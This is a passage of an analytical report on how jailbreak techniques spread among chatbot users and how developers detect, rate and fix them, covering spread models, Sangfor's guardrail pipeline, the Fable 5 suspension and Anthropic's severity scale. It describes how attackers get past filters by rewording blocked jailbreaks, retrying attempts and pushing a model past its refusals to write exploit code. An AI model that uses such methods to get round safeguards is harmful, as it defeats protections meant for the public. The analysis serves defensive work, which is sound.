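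The amount of warning also depends on which event the developer is trying to get ahead of. Anthropic says it and its partners aim to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious people can use them. If one carrier in a million is dangerous, as in the earlier example, and δ is 0.01, the mean gap between notice and the first dangerous user is 13.8 days with daily doubling. The chance of at least a week's warning is 99 percent, compared with 7 percent for arrival on the second chatbot. The estimates for the first dangerous user again assume that dangerous people are scattered at random among the carriers.

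### A public post, a private group and a harm

Suppose a forum post gives a technique to 1,000 people at once, and together they bring it to the developer's attention at a rate of ten times per day. The developer then notices it after a couple of hours on average, and ten times out of eleven this happens before the technique reaches another platform. But because 1,000 people can already carry it across, the chance of a full day's warning is only 20 percent, compared with 83 percent when the technique starts with one person. Better monitoring barely helps, since even noticing immediately would raise the chance only to 24 percent. The argument fails here because the spread isn't gradual.

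A developer who sees a post also has to check whether it describes a real jailbreak. Before Anthropic could dismiss the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, it had to examine the hacker's examples. As Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also searched recent usage for signs of a real bypass and found none. If a developer has only hours of warning, such checks can take up most of that time.

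On March 31, 2026, the hacker Trim published a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude. On July 24, Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian news article, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, that cybercriminals had begun to test and spread the method. A developer who relied on the press would have learned of it almost four months after the tutorial appeared.

A private group has the opposite problem. In the earlier example of twenty people who keep a technique secret, each would take it to a second chatbot at a rate of 0.001 per day but, being careful, would bring it to the developer's notice at a rate of only 0.0001 per day. The developer therefore notices before the technique reaches the second chatbot only one time in eleven. When the developer does notice first, there is an 87 percent chance of at least another week, which is enough time for many repairs. The two months that Clymer and colleagues'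 example allows for noticing would not help much, since the chance of notice within 60 days is 11 percent.

For a group like this, the developer's warning depends almost entirely on raising δ, for example by paying members to report the technique or buying it from them. Groups that sell jailbreaks are easier to find because sellers usually have to advertise, as Trim did in Mascellino's account. But an advertisement may reveal only that a jailbreak exists, in which case the developer still has to find out how it works.

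In the last case, the developer learns of a technique only because somebody has used it to cause serious harm, so the developer gets no warning before that harm. It probably gets no warning before the technique reaches another platform either. If one carrier in a million is dangerous and the number of carriers doubles daily, the technique reaches a second chatbot an average of 10.5 days before it reaches the first dangerous person. The attack takes more time, so the developer finds out even later.

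Developers could notice a technique earlier in two ways, though neither helps when a single answer is enough to do the damage. *Rapid Response* raises the possibility that people will try a jailbreak on a mild request, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, so a developer who monitors mild misuse might catch it early. The attack may also require weeks of conversation with the model, which gives the developer many chances to spot it before the harm occurs.

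## How long a response takes, and what happens after a fix

Whether three days of warning is enough depends on how long the developer takes to respond. Responding takes six steps: someone reports the technique, staff reproduce it, they rate its severity, engineers build a countermeasure, testers try it out, and the company releases it. The most detailed published timings come from a supplier of filters, not from a company that makes large chatbots.

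### From report to release

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates its guardrail, a small AI model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. When staff did the work by hand, each new threat took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026, a mostly automated system has done the work in 16 hours. Staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and assembling examples. The system then takes five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, three to check them and six to retrain the guardrail. Two of the six threats the paper follows closely needed another eight hours of training.

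The system dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months. The other was an attack in a language that AI models handle poorly. After two failed attempts, it went back to the staff. If that record is typical, about one fix in fifteen will miss a one-day target, no matter how much warning developers get.

The 16 hours don't include the time before staff know about the threat or the time between finishing a guardrail and releasing it. Ming and colleagues mention a release review but don't say how long it takes. The system also needs at least 30 examples to start. For a new jailbreak, staff can collect these from several places, including their own testing. For a new kind of harmful request, an automatic monitor alerts them only after it finds 30 similar conversations. In the branching model with daily doubling, the 30th sighting comes 5.7 days after the first on average, so a method that could start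 from one example would save far more time than faster training.

Testing a fix can take longer than the rest of the response. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new set of Anthropic's filters alongside live traffic for a month to see how often the filters would block requests. An urgent fix needs less testing than a new system like that one. To measure a blocking rate of 0.05 percent to within a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 100 blocked requests, or about 200,000 requests in all, which a large chatbot receives in minutes.

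Checking that attackers can't get past the fix is slower. Testers have to search for 300 hours without finding a way through before the developer can be 95 percent confident that finding one takes them at least 100 hours on average. Twenty testers working eight hours a day would need about two days. A developer in a hurry will probably release the fix first and keep testing it afterwards.

| Step | Published duration |
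|---|---|
| Report | None in Sangfor's or Anthropic's accounts |
| Reproduction | About 2 hours at Sangfor, including assembling examples |
| Severity rating | None in Anthropic's draft framework |
| Countermeasure | 14 hours at Sangfor, or 22 with extra training |
| Testing | A month for a new set of Anthropic filters |
| Release | None in Sangfor's account |

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best-known response to a jailbreak report was not the 19-day repair it appears to be. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

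A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Besides the model's own refusals, Fable 5 has a second layer of protection, separate filters called classifiers that block dangerous requests whether or not the model refuses them. In its rebuttal, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said that the hacker had got the model to continue past its refusals, a weakness of nearly all such models, but that this doesn't switch off the classifiers. Anyone trying to reproduce a reported jailbreak therefore has to find out which layer failed.

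The Amazon researchers whose report led to the shutdown had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received the US government's order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

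Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model in use by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unblocked requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

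On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier that blocks the reported technique also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

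Anthropic doesn't say when it began or finished training the classifier. It had reviewed what it believed was the Amazon report by June 12, so the 18 days to June 30 are an upper limit for the engineering, testing and negotiations together. (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days to June 30, but the nineteenth day was July 1.) Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards, which suggests its return depended on permission rather than a better filter. Unless Amazon had the model before launch, its researchers found the technique and Anthropic reviewed it within three days.

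If response time is measured until a countermeasure works, the response on Fable 5 took hours, because nobody could use the technique there once the model was off. The 19 days are how long customers went without the model. A forecaster who mistakenly used 19 days as the response time, for a technique whose carriers double daily, would expect the number of carriers to grow about 500,000-fold before the fix.

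### A severity scale without deadlines

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a scale with its partners, so that companies and governments could describe a jailbreak's seriousness in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four measures, adds up the scores to get a level, and can then raise that level but not lower it.

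Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If this score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find Log4Shell. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

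Breadth is the number of targets or tasks that the jailbreak works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the recipe into a working attack once they have it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the recipe. IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle grade of discoverability, between public and confidential, for techniques that ordinary testing would find.

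| Measure | Nearest quantity in the spread model |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since it describes the harm each dangerous user can do |
| Breadth | Sharing rate (α), because more people have a use for a broad technique |
| Ease of weaponization | The rate (h) at which it reaches someone able to use it |
| Discoverability | Rate of independent discovery (ν), and the number of carriers so far |

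These matches are loose, and nothing on the scale corresponds to the crossing rate or the detection rate. A rating can also go out of date quickly. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, and the risk is proportional to the number of carriers. If that number doubles daily, it grows 128-fold in a week, which raises the risk by about three levels. The discoverability score might not change in that week if the technique is spreading through private chats. Ratings should therefore be dated, and the developer should repeat them while the technique is spreading.

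The draft sets no deadline for any level. Anthropic says separately that for the most severe class it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". That commitment takes effect only after staff have received, reproduced and rated the report, and it covers only the start of deployment. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, at which point developers have no warning time left.

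Ordinary software has firmer rules for fixing flaws. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that in June 2026 the US cyber defense agency gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws. The rule applies to organisations that use the software, and they can comply by disconnecting a machine. An AI developer could accept a similar rule if restricting access counted as compliance. Promising a finished filter within three days would be much harder, because some jailbreaks have no quick fix.

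### Learning from one example

In 2024 Peng and colleagues measured how well a filter can learn from very few examples. Their paper, *Rapid Response*, covers six types of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. For each type, the researchers gave a defence one or more successful attacks as examples. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learned from those.

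The best of five methods retrained the filter on the imitations and on harmless requests. Given one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type more than 240-fold, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. For unseen, altered versions of the attacks, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Without the imitations, about 12 percent of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent with the full set of them. A method that wrote text-matching rules also did well against the original attacks but did noticeably worse against altered ones.

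The researchers chose the alterations in advance, so no attacker searched the new filter for gaps. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

*JailbreaksOverTime* reports that a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and then left unchanged missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgments cut the overall miss rate from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, and using human labels instead did no better. But if a new technique appears at a random time, the next weekly retraining is 3.5 days away on average, several times as long as Sangfor's whole cycle.

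Retraining of this kind works only while jailbreaks change gradually. The retrained detector caught only 10 percent and 14 percent of successful attacks from two machine-generated types that were absent from its training data. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51 percent and 79 percent, but it falsely flagged about 1 percent of ordinary traffic. The paper suggests using it to alert analysts. Both results assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

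Newer results from live use suggest that updating a guardrail can help against altered versions of known attacks. Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's guardrail on published attacks that resembled those in its training data but were not included in it. Its score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 71–82 before the updates to 92–97 after them. They also tested a competing system that updates itself when requests look unusual, but it never reacted to two of the three new kinds of harmful content because those requests looked ordinary. Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat, partly so that attackers can't corrupt the guardrail by feeding it false examples.

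### What a fix does to the spread

In the model, a fix leaves the number of carriers unchanged, because people still know the technique. The fix lowers the sharing rate and usually raises the loss rate.

Suppose people pass on a technique only if it works for them. A filter that stops it for a fraction x of them reduces the sharing rate to α(1 − x), so the number of carriers stops growing once

x > 1 − 1/R,

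where R is α/β, as before. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of a population they need to vaccinate. With R = 2, stopping the technique for half the people is enough. With R = 10 it takes nine tenths. If carriers never lose interest, a partial fix can only slow the growth.

A filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts may still let the technique work for more than 1 percent of people, because people can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent, since a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. Making 69 attempts also gives the developer many chances to notice the account.

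Lowering the sharing rate has a more lasting effect than removing carriers. If the number of carriers doubles daily and the developer removes half of them, the removal delays the spread by one day, and growth then continues at the same rate. A week later there are 64 times as many carriers as before the removal. If the developer instead halves the growth rate, there are about 11 times as many carriers after a week as there were at the start.

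A fix on one chatbot gives others only indirect protection. Suppose 100 people know a technique when the first chatbot's developer blocks it, and all sharing stops at once. Each person still takes it to a second chatbot at a rate of 0.001 per day and loses interest after ten days on average. The chance that at least one of them tries it on the second chatbot is 63 percent. If they lose interest after two days on average, the chance is 18 percent. If they lose interest after ten days but the fix doesn't quite end the sharing, so that each person recruits half a person on average in that time, the chance is 86 percent.

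### When someone alters the technique

After a fix, some carriers will try to change the technique until it works again. Shen and colleagues reported in 2023 that modest rewording restored much of the effect of jailbreaks that an update had blocked. A version that passes the new filter is a new type in the branching process. It starts with one carrier and may die out, but the fix doesn't limit its spread.

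Suppose 1,000 people know the original technique when the fix arrives. Nobody recruits anyone after that, but each carrier keeps trying for four days on average, for a total of 4,000 carrier-days. If each carrier finds working alterations at a rate of 0.001 per day, the group finds four on average. If half of all new versions die out early, the expected number that take off is two, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent. The table compares this filter with one that also blocks 90 percent of those alterations.

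| Carriers when the fix arrives | Chance that an altered version takes off, narrow filter | The same, broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | almost certain | 86% |

Blocking nine tenths of the alterations has the same effect as fixing the technique when it has a tenth as many carriers. If the number of carriers doubles daily, a developer could therefore spend up to 3.3 extra days on the broader filter and be no worse off against altered versions. But the original keeps working during those days, so for a dangerous technique it is usually better to release the narrow filter at once and replace it later.

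Each fix still gains some time. If an altered version takes off and doubles daily, it needs another 9.8 days on average to reach 1,000 carriers. If the developer always responds at that point, an average of about six more versions will take off in turn before a fix holds with the narrow filter, compared with about 0.2 with the broad filter. A fix gains less time if the new version appears in the same forum thread as the old one, because hundreds of people who want it may already be reading.

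### Blocking, banning, suspending and warning

A developer can do other things besides building a filter, and they differ in how fast they work and whom they affect.

| Response | Speed | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours to weeks | The technique and some altered versions, on one service | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Account bans | Potentially minutes, once staff know whom to ban | Identified carriers, on one service | Wrongly banned users |
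| Suspending the model | Hours | Every technique, on one model | Every user loses the model |
| Warning other developers | As fast as a message, plus their own repair time | Services the technique may not have reached | The warning may leak |

Filters now block far fewer requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system blocked 0.05 percent of live queries, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier one. In 1,736 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness. Filters that a company sets cautiously under pressure can still inconvenience users for weeks. Fable 5 launched with biology safeguards that often passed a user's question to a weaker model. On August 7, more than five weeks after the model's return, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these switches by about 85 percent.

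Developers can block less legitimate work by loosening the filters for people they have checked. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering security professionals three levels of access with less blocking, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). This makes it easier to keep strict filters for everyone else, but a stolen account from the programme would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

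To ban the people who used a jailbreak, a developer needs records of its use. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it can search past conversations once it knows what to look for. With daily doubling and a detection rate of 0.01, the developer almost always notices a technique within 30 days of its discovery. With weekly doubling, it takes longer than 30 days three times in ten, and by then the records of the earliest uses are gone. The earliest users may include the discoverer, the person most able to produce another version. Banned users can also open new accounts or move to a competitor, so a ban may raise the crossing rate.

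Suspension is the only one of these measures that doesn't require understanding the technique, so it suits a severe jailbreak that nobody can yet block. If Anthropic's tests are right, suspending Fable 5 in response to the Amazon report took the model away from its users for little protection, because anyone could have got the same results from other models that day.

Warning other developers takes little effort and can save them days. Suppose a rival can build a filter in one day. With daily doubling and the rates used earlier, an immediate warning gives the rival an 83 percent chance of being ready before the technique arrives, and a two-day delay reduces that to 55 percent. Anthropic promises to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when it finds a significant jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. That commitment doesn't mention rival developers,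 though Anthropic is working on the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A rival that receives only a severity rating would know how worried to be, but not what to block. *Rapid Response* suggests that one working example may be enough to train a useful filter, but an attacker could use the same example. If each of 20 recipients has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent. If the technique is already on a public forum, a leak does little further damage, so the developer should send the example to everyone at once. If a trusted researcher reported the technique in confidence, it makes more sense to start with the few developers whose models it is known to work on.
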